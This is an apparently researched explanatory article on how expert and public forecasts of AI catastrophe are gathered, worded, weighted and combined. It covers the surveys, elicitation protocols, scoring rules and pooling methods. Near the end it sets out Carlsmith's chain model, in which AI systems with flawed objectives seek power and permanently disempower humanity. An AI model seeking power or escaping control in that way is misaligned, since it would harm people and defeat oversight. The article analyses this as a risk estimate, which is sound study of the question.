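| Delphi study | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | 2030 | No added safeguards | More than 10% for each of 18 risks (mean) |
| LEAP, experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Nothing | 62% (median) |

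Suppose a forecaster agrees with LEAP's median expert about both futures, and thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance. Her overall probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

If she also thinks that one in five such catastrophes would end in extinction, her probability that one happens and ends in extinction is 0.88%. Her 10% matches the median researcher's answer in the AI Impacts survey, but her probability of extinction is much closer to that of the 2022 superforecasters. She might still answer 10% to the AI Impacts question if she thinks there is a 9% chance that people survive but permanently lose power to machines. We couldn't tell from her LEAP answer whether she thinks this.

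The Delphi figure causes the most confusion. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills all humans, remarked that not all estimates are that alarming, and then gave the Delphi result as a 10% chance of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Losing $100 billion is certainly less alarming than losing everybody. But the experts did not give a single 10% for AI as a whole. They gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks. If each of those risks had exactly a 10% chance and they were all independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

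1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

The risks are surely not independent, since a cyberattack might come from a dangerous capability and count under both headings. If they overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be only 10%. The combined chance could be almost anywhere above that, and the separate percentages aren't enough to determine it.

An event can also meet these thresholds through either deaths or financial losses, and the two are not equally hard to reach. The Delphi study sets its threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which works out to $100,000 per death, so the financial threshold is far easier to meet. A cyberattack that shut down several large banks for a month could qualify without killing anyone. LEAP uses the same $100 billion but only 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death, which makes the death threshold easier to meet. One airliner crash would be enough if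 AI caused it. The Delphi study also counts intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy, and people could argue for years over whether either had happened.

LEAP's smaller event, any AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, allows a rough comparison between the two panels. The median LEAP expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts used a higher death threshold, 1 million, and the same financial one, and gave more than 10% to each of 18 separate risks by 2030. Unless those risks overlap almost entirely, the Delphi panel was more worried.

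Several things could explain why the Delphi study's estimates are higher than LEAP's. The Delphi study counts intangible harms and assumes that nobody adds safeguards. It reports means, while LEAP reports medians, which are usually lower for questions like these. Its experts also considered 24 dangers one at a time, and people often give a higher total when they consider the parts of a risk separately. The two groups may also disagree about the risks themselves.

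Which group looks most worried also depends on the threshold. LEAP's superforecasters put the smaller event at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the general public. In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction. The two results come from different people four years apart, but someone could reasonably expect both that AI will cause serious accidents and that humanity will survive them.

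### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts has tested how wording affects answers to its own question. Besides the general version, it gave some researchers a version about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI systems, and others a version limited to the next 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four questions of this type in the 2023 round, including an older one about good and bad outcomes. The median answer was 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for the other three.

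This is the wrong way round, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could wipe people out, so it can't be more likely than AI wiping people out by any means. Different researchers saw different versions, so no individual made this mistake, but the group's answers are inconsistent. The likely reason is that "inability to control" suggests how the event would happen, which makes it easier to imagine and so makes it seem more probable. Across the wordings in 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. In 2024, AI Impacts got a mean of 18.2% by combining answers to the three newer versions, which ask slightly different questions.

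Researchers were first asked the older question in the 2016 round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports. They gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. The medians were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g human extinction)". These add up to only 80%, so together they can't represent one person's consistent view. The question also assumes that such machines arrive, so its 5% is an estimate of something different from the 5% that researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or disempowerment, and it would be misleading to present the two as an unbroken trend.

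Unlike the extinction question, this format shows how many optimistic researchers also see a chance of extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. An article could accurately describe someone in that 48% as an optimist or as a person who fears catastrophe.

The largest wording effect in the AI Impacts surveys is in forecasts of automation, not catastrophe. One version asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and another asks when every occupation could be fully automated. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations, as Portfolio reports. The dates should be close, since occupations are made up of tasks, but they are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts says it isn't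 clear why. If wording affects experts' answers this much in their own field, it would be odd to assume that their extinction estimates are less sensitive to it.

Open questions give different results again. More than 4,000 AI researchers answered a survey, published in March 2026, that asked for their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with a median of 10%, because someone can see a one-in-ten chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry more about fake videos this year. In the AI Impacts survey itself, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. People arguing over whether researchers are worried about extinction quote either the 3% or the 10%, depending on which supports their side.

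Questions about policy have the same problem. AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace of development would make researchers most optimistic for the next five years, and 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted in the two years between the surveys. But "frontier development" covers only the most advanced systems, so a researcher could want a pause there and faster progress everywhere else. Measuring any shift would require repeating the old question word for word. AI Impacts mostly does this with its own surveys, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that almost all the questions match those of 2016 and 2022.

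### Percentages, odds and examples

The most striking wording effect appeared when the XPT's organisers surveyed members of the public for comparison with the forecasters. Respondents asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for odds ("1 in so many") and gave different examples of familiar probabilities as a guide, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

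The format and the examples changed at the same time, so it is hard to say which caused the drop. People see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where most numbers lie between 5% and 95%, and long odds in lotteries, so the format alone may affect what size of number seems normal. The examples could have the same effect, since someone who has just read about the chance of dying by lightning will think in tiny numbers.

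In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader proposed adding the experiment's two missing conditions. One group would see percentages with rare events as examples, such as 0.0003% for being killed by lightning, and another would see odds with everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. Lower answers in the first group would mean that the rare examples had reduced the estimates, while lower answers in the second would mean that the odds format had. That reader expected the examples to matter more, another expected the format to, and they were willing to bet on it.

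Neither figure from the public is much evidence about the risk of extinction. Someone whose answer can move from 5% to 1 in 15 million doesn't really have a probability in mind, and is probably turning a feeling such as "possible, but very unlikely" into whatever number looks appropriate on that form.

The tournament did not test whether the same happens to experts, though the answer matters a great deal. An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but he thought it would be smaller for the tournament's participants. Many of the experts already had a view about these risks, and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. This is plausible, but a critic in the same discussion replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If a change of format lowered the experts' answers only a thousandfold, their 3% would become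 about 1 in 33,000.

The experts had their own anchors, however. An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards it, even when people know it may be irrelevant. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts: 5% four times, 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. An expert with no firm opinion could have concluded from this list that 5% was normal, 10% was bold and anything higher was eccentric. One participant who put extinction from AI at 22% suspected afterwards that this had happened to others. The experts' median of 3% is therefore not wholly independent support for the earlier estimates. Leaving out the list would also have had a drawback, because people forecast better when they know what others have already worked out.

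### Predicting the world or predicting the panel

One LEAP question asked forecasters to predict how the panel itself would judge in 2030 whether AI progress had been "rapid", because nobody will be able to look that up. The Institute first reported the result as though it were the probability of the scenario, and corrected this after the blogger titotal analysed the question.

The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to call progress "rapid" can differ widely from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster is sure that progress will be mixed, and that in 2030 a quarter of the panel will call it rapid while the rest choose something slower. Asked what share will choose "rapid", she answers 25%, though she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. A second forecaster sees a 25% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone calls it rapid, and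 a 75% chance that nobody does. His expected share is also 25%. A report that both see "a 25% chance of rapid progress" would be accurate only for the second forecaster.

To get an overall probability of catastrophe from LEAP's slow and rapid columns, readers have to weight each risk figure by the probability of its scenario, as in the 4.4% example above. If they used a predicted share of votes instead, they would give the 10% the wrong weight, and the error would be easy to miss because the two kinds of number look the same.

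### Who gets an invitation, and who replies

These figures also depend on who gave them. AI Impacts invites people who publish at academic venues. Portfolio points out that frontier companies have been publishing less there, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. Those researchers know the newest systems best and have the most money at stake. Nobody knows whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

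Who chooses to reply may also skew the results. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, and a reader of its published summary objected that people who worry about AI may be keener to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests instead that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about how far the field will get. Those researchers might give a higher risk, because more powerful AI is more dangerous, or a lower one, because they like the technology.

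In 2024, 51% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%. To see how much a difference in response rates could matter, suppose these worried researchers were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. The ratio of worried to unworried researchers among everyone invited would then be 51/49 divided by *k*.

| If worried researchers were | Share of all invited researchers who are worried |
|---|---|
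| Half as likely to reply | 68% |
| Equally likely to reply | 51% |
| Twice as likely to reply | 34% |
| Five times as likely to reply | 17% |

If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, which seems plausible for a long survey about the future of AI, the true median would be below 10%. But about a third of researchers would still see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction or something comparably bad. If they were five times as likely to reply, the share would be one in six. So non-response could easily have changed the headline median, but only an extreme bias would mean that serious concern is rare among researchers. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys' robustness, and she partly blames the terse write-up of the 2022 round. She seems to be right on the narrower claim that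 worry is widespread among published researchers.

The smaller panels can't make even that claim, because they don't start from a list of everyone in the field. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that treats extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, so this difference could explain part of the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the attendance figures are equally consistent with people having joined the movement because they had studied the risk and found it serious, in which case removing them would remove some of the best-informed experts.

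Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that it is unusual for a busy professional, though not for someone who already forecasts as a hobby, to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. He proposed that a fairer comparison group would be academics in unrelated fields who would have to give up the same amount of time. Participants also complained of careless work, and some recalled teammates who had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

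Survey estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people from the community that works on AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a conference, and their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event whose organisers put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people who had come to hear about the subject. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

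Self-selection is the obvious explanation for the Harvard result, but nobody can say how much of the gap with AI Impacts it accounts for, because the surveys also differed in other ways. The Harvard organisers added a remark in brackets about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which makes the answer a conditional forecast. They also offered ranges to tick, including one from 40% to 60%, whereas AI Impacts let people write any number. More than two years of rapid progress in AI had also passed between the two surveys.

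The AI Impacts organisers could find out fairly cheaply whether people who ignored the first invitation hold different views from the other respondents. They could pick a few hundred of these people at random, offer them enough money to answer a single question, and compare their answers with the rest. With 200 replies, they could estimate the share of worried researchers in that group to within about seven percentage points, provided that most of those picked agreed to answer.

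## How are individual judgments elicited and combined into one figure?

In formal expert elicitation, a facilitator trains the experts, gives them all the same evidence, and has them defend and revise their numbers before anyone combines them. This makes it much harder to give a hasty answer than in a survey, where someone can write down a probability of human extinction in a few seconds. Engineers began to work this way in the 1970s, and analysts have since used the method for volcanoes, food poisoning and melting ice sheets, where decisions can't wait for enough data. AI has the same shortage of data, which is why Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend formal elicitation for it in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

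### From choosing experts to recording dissent

Suppose an organiser wants the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2050. Her hardest decision may be whom to ask. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop whose participants wanted experts who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, such as computer security, but noted that such people are rare. Skilled generalist forecasters could fill some of the places, though participants doubted that their skill would carry over to very technical questions. Touzet and colleagues recommend a diverse panel because individual biases then partly cancel out. Biases cancel only if they differ, so she should invite both known sceptics and known worriers, and ask everyone about their financial interests.

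Before the panel meets, she tries the questions on one or two outside specialists. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, strongly encourage this dry run because it exposes ambiguous wording. The experts then train by giving probabilities and ranges on an unrelated subject, such as the weather, and seeing how often the truth falls outside their ranges.

Everyone then gets the same evidence file, with test results, incident reports and the best arguments on each side. Earlier forecasts can act as anchors, as the list given to XPT participants may have done, so the organiser could withhold them until the first estimates are in and share them before the revision. The forecasts could not then have influenced the first estimates, and the organiser could see how far they moved people in the revision.

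Each expert first writes down an estimate and the reasons for it in private. If the most famous expert spoke first, the others might adjust their estimates towards that one, and five answers would contain little more information than one. The organiser then shows the estimates without names, and the experts exchange reasons. They may find that they were answering different questions, for instance because only some of them counted misuse by terrorists. Each expert then privately revises the estimate or keeps it.

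The organiser should keep each person's first and final answers and the reasons for any change. If four people finish at 2% and one at 30%, readers need to see the 30% and the argument for it in that person's own words.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Established protocols arrange these steps differently. In a Delphi study, such as the one with 272 experts, participants usually do not meet. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which participants make a private estimate, talk with each other, and then make a second private estimate. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the group is asked to agree on a final answer.

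| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| How experts exchange reasons | Anonymously, through the organiser | In a guided discussion | In a guided meeting |
| Where the final figure comes from | The last round of individual answers | The second private estimates | The group's agreement |
| Main danger | People may not notice that they read the question differently | Confident speakers may sway the others | Agreement may hide dissent |

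*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* explains how to run the process remotely, which makes it easier to recruit busy people in several countries. For each question, the guide recommends asking experts in turn for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.

In SHELF, experts also start with the extremes. They give a minimum and a maximum, then a median, then quartiles, because starting with a best guess would tend to anchor the range around it and make it too narrow (Williams, Wilson and Wilson 2020, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*). The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the group discusses the differences. People who disagree strongly may never settle on a common belief, so they instead judge what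 a "rational impartial observer" would think after hearing the discussion. An expert can accept that such an observer would say 5% while still believing 20% herself. Judging as the observer helps the group reach an answer, but in a dispute over AI, a reader would want to know the expert's own 20%.

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with two mathematical methods of combining experts' judgments, in an elicitation for a clinical trial on motor neurone disease. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single elicitation about a diagnostic test, and doctors have far more relevant experience with such tests than anyone has with an AI catastrophe. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five protocols for health care decisions and note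 that the field has no prescriptive guidance on using them.

IDEA looks like the best fit for a public estimate of AI risk. It lets experts clear up misunderstandings in conversation and gives the organiser individual answers she can publish.

### Weighting experts by their record

Unlike these protocols, Roger Cooke's classical model requires the organiser to check how well each expert gives probabilities. The organiser mixes the real questions with seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If her percentiles are well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between her 5th and 50th, 45% between her 50th and 95th, and 5% above her 95th.

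Call these expected shares *p* and the shares she actually gets *s*. With *N* seed questions, the mismatch is

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where Σ means adding up over the four intervals. Her calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly honest expert would get a mismatch at least as large as *T* by bad luck. Organisers read it off a standard statistical curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

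Calibration alone would reward people who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by an information score:

*I* = average over the seed questions of Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*),

where *r* is the fraction of the whole plausible range that each interval covers. For a quantity between 0 and 100, percentiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cut-off. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions.

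Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions of this kind. For simplicity, nobody falls below the cut-off.

| Typical 90% range | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 77% |
| 30 to 70 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 22% |
| 40 to 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 1% |

The expert with the narrowest ranges is five times as informative as the one with the widest, but her ranges miss the true answer six times out of ten, so her answers get almost no weight. Small differences in calibration scores are much less meaningful. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% ranges on ten questions. One scored 0.39 instead of 0.83 because four of that expert's medians matched the true answer exactly, and the formula counts an exact match as falling in the interval below the median.

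Experts as poorly calibrated as the one in the last row are common. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies, and 75.1% of them had a calibration score below 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. These experts were answering questions from their own fields, so a job title or a publication list is poor evidence that someone's probabilities are well calibrated.

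### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared equal weights with performance weights on 49 studies. They set the performance weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested both approaches on the rest. Performance weights got the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found the same in 26 of 33 studies, but those 33 are among the later 49, so the two results are not independent.

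Most of the advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. On the test questions, they had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54), but made up for this with more informative answers. Whether this is better overall depends on how much one values a narrow range. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early tests judged the method on the same seed questions used to set the weights, and with the same formula. Using separate questions for setting the weights and testing them fixes the first problem, but scoring the results with the same formula still favours Cooke's method.

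Results on other measures are mixed. Colson and Cooke report that, in an exhaustive test on older data, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median 74% of the time. Calleo graded simulated panels with a different score and found that Cooke's usual weights, with the optimised cut-off, did little or no better than equal weights, while the same weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13 to 19%.

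Other researchers have tested the method by removing one seed question at a time, and one such analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke rightly object that this test is biased against the method, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. But the method's inventor co-wrote the most favourable tests, so the safest conclusion is that performance weights probably help a bit with measurable quantities.

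Weighting experts by their scores on seed questions can give one expert nearly all the weight. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, the method put 98.2% of the weight on a single expert, although every expert who had answered all the seed questions scored below 0.001. Reporting the result as the panel's view would have misled readers.

### What seed questions could test about AI catastrophe

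An organiser could write decent seed questions about AI, such as how many points the best model will gain on a named test by next June, or how many AI incidents a named database will record this year. Hanea and Nane rate predictions from the same field as the most desirable kind of seed question. The answers would arrive within months and show which experts give ranges that are far too narrow, and which consistently expect too much or too little progress.

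Seed questions wouldn't show who is right about catastrophe. Someone who forecasts test scores perfectly may still be wrong about whether a superintelligent system would want to harm people, or whether governments would stop it in time. Two experts could have the same excellent record on seed questions, yet one could put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the other at 50%. Cooke's model would give them equal weight, so it wouldn't narrow their disagreement.

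The question format doesn't fit either. Hanea and Nane want seed questions in exactly the same form as the real ones, because skill at one kind of judgment may not transfer to another. But people normally use the model for quantities that can take any value in a range, and a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Testing probabilities of yes-or-no events takes many more questions, particularly when the probabilities are small. If an expert gives 0.1% to each of a series of unrelated events that really have a 1% chance, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but it would take about 300 such events to have a 95% chance of seeing even one happen.

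Questions about AI would also be closely related. A single breakthrough could push up test scores, incidents and investment together, and make a careful expert look wrong on all of them. Calleo estimates that the 21 seed questions in the study of political violence carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. If every pair of questions had a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them would carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

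Seed questions are therefore worth using to identify experts whose ranges nobody should trust. They can't settle an argument between 0.1% and 50%.

### Paying people for honest forecasts

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy with a scoring rule such as the Brier score, where lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

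The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same forecast of an 80% chance of rain, it is ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more severely than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

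Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance of rain is 70% and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% instead, it worsens to 0.25.

Scoring rules do not reward honest forecasts of human extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100. If it does, nobody will be around to calculate her score or collect a prize. She can be paid only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 while 0% gets a perfect 0. The logarithmic rule also favours 0%, with a score of 0 instead of −0.11. A forecaster who cares only about her score should therefore say 0% whatever she believes, and larger prizes would strengthen that incentive. If a catastrophe left survivors, someone could calculate the scores,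 but a prize in 2100 is a weak incentive for a person who is 50 today.

The XPT's organisers tried to get round this with reciprocal scoring. Hadshar explains in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute that, for dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others most accurately got the best scores. Organisers can calculate these scores as soon as the forecasts are in.

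The idea is that a skilled group trying hard to find the truth will end up near it, so the best way to predict its median is to look for the truth yourself. This works if people expect the other group to reason well, but fails if they have a better clue to its answer, such as knowing what it usually says. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, but everybody knows that respectable forecasters say 1%. A participant who predicts 1% will win, and nobody has a financial reason to point out the error.

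The tournament's results don't show which of these happened. Among AI experts, the top fifth on reciprocal scoring gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. If reciprocal scores identify good forecasters, the true risk may be much lower than the headline figures. But the top fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, not because they were better at predicting experts. Hadshar acknowledges that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their scores may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's opinions, which is a poor reason to trust their estimates of extinction.

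### Five experts, three answers

The experts' answers must then be combined. Suppose five experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 13.2% (66.1% / 5), and their median is 5%.

A less familiar rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The five experts' odds are 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives odds of about 0.036, which convert to a probability of 0.036/1.036 = 3.5%.

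The same five opinions can therefore give a headline figure of 3.5%, 5% or 13.2%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Changing a single answer shows what each rule is sensitive to.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest rises from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

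The argument for using the mean is that one of the experts may be right, and we don't know which. If each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the laws of probability give exactly 13.2%. The mean suits a decision-maker who has to prepare for the worst, because it gives weight to the 50% estimate. But it also lets one expert add eight percentage points to the result by raising an estimate from 50% to 90%.

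The median protects against such a person, and against anyone who exaggerates to influence the result. But it also ignores how extreme the other answers are. It would still be 5% if the two highest answers were 6% and 7%.

The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether the experts' answers are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose all five experts learn something that doubles the odds of a catastrophe. Each could update first and let the organiser pool the new answers, or the organiser could pool the original answers and then double the odds of the result. Either way, the geometric mean of odds gives 6.7%. With the ordinary mean, updating first gives 19.3% and pooling first gives 23.4%.

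Its weakness is that anyone who answers zero forces the group's answer to zero, as Williams and colleagues point out for this family of rules. An organiser might quietly replace the zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number she picks. If our most optimistic expert had said zero, replacing that answer with one in ten thousand would give a pooled risk of 2.2%, while one in a hundred million would give 0.4%.

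Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can produce a range that none of them believes. Cooke and colleagues describe two experts whose 90% ranges run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and lies entirely outside both. Averaging the full distributions keeps both possibilities and shows readers that the experts disagree.

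Each of these rules depends on an assumption about why the experts differ, so none is neutral. The organiser should name her rule before she sees the answers, so that she can't pick the one that gives the result she wants. She should also publish all five answers, so that readers can apply a different rule and see that the "5%" combines answers that differ by as much as a factor of 500.

### Very small probabilities

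People can learn what a 20% chance of rain means from a few months of forecasts, but they would need thousands of occasions to learn the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in ten thousand. A percentage scale makes this worse, because 0.1% and 0.0001% are at practically the same point on it and both may get rounded to zero. Hanea and Nane report that experts estimating a very small percentage sometimes put their 5th percentile at exactly 0%, which rules out any chance that the true value is lower.

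Asking for odds of "1 in so many" makes small differences in probability easier to express, but it doesn't make anyone better informed. Hanea and Nane say that thinking in relative frequencies sometimes helps, so a facilitator might ask in how many of 10,000 worlds like ours AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. However, the XPT's survey of the public showed that changing the format and examples can change the answers substantially.

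Comparison events give people something familiar to judge against. An expert could say whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than rolling two sixes (1 in 36), getting ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000) or getting twenty (about 1 in a million). Any example can pull answers towards it, so half the panel should work down from the most likely event and half should work up from the least likely. If the two halves give very different answers, the order of the examples is affecting them, and the organiser should report that.

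Breaking an event into steps replaces one tiny probability with several moderate ones, which people are more comfortable judging, but errors in the steps multiply. If a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong and an expert gives each a 30% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the total probability is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. At 40% each, it is 1.02%, about four times as high, and few people can tell 30% from 40% on questions like these. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster, which makes the total too low.

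It is still worth asking each expert for the probability both directly and as a product of the probabilities of each step. If an expert says 0.01% when asked directly but her steps multiply to 1%, at least one estimate is wrong. The facilitator should show her both numbers and ask whether she gave any step too high a probability or forgot a danger when she answered directly.

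## Can the risk be calculated from a model of how harm would occur?

A risk model is an explicit chain or network of steps from a cause to a harm, with a probability for each step. Asking an expert for the probability of each step towards a disaster, as well as of the disaster itself, produces a small risk model. For AI, most of the probabilities in such models are still opinions.

### Carlsmith's six steps

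The best-known model of an AI catastrophe is a chain of six steps. Joseph Carlsmith set it out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He considers only the danger that people lose control of AI systems that seek power because their objectives are flawed. The outcome he models is an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, but so could a future in which people survive and permanently lose power to machines.

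Each probability in the chain assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at skills such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
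| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* notes that he doesn't seem to have published which steps he changed, so readers can't tell why he became more worried. Modest increases could have been enough, since raising the two 40% estimates to 46%, the two 65% estimates to 75% and the 80% estimate to 92% gives a total of 10.4%.

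The reviewers disagreed far more than that. Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to give their own probabilities for the steps, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve reviewers. Their totals ran from far below 1% to more than 75%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters the same questions. People can use the same model and still reach very different answers, though the model makes it easier to see where they differ.

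### Does a long chain make the risk look too small?

Multiplying six probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Someone who knew nothing about AI and filled in Carlsmith's chain with random numbers between 10% and 90% would get about 1.6% on average, because each number would average 50% and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. Critics call the resulting underestimate the "multiple stage fallacy", and the superforecasters answered an extra question about it.

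A model can understate the risk by leaving out routes to catastrophe. In Carlsmith's chain, the catastrophe doesn't happen if the incentives to build such systems are weak, but a single government might build one anyway. The chain also leaves out deliberate misuse of AI by terrorists and dictators. The product of the six probabilities is therefore only a minimum for the total risk, even if all six are right.

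Correlation between the steps can cause a larger error. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is inherently hard to control. If it is, each of three further steps has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Looked at separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying them gives 12.5%. The true probability that all three happen is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

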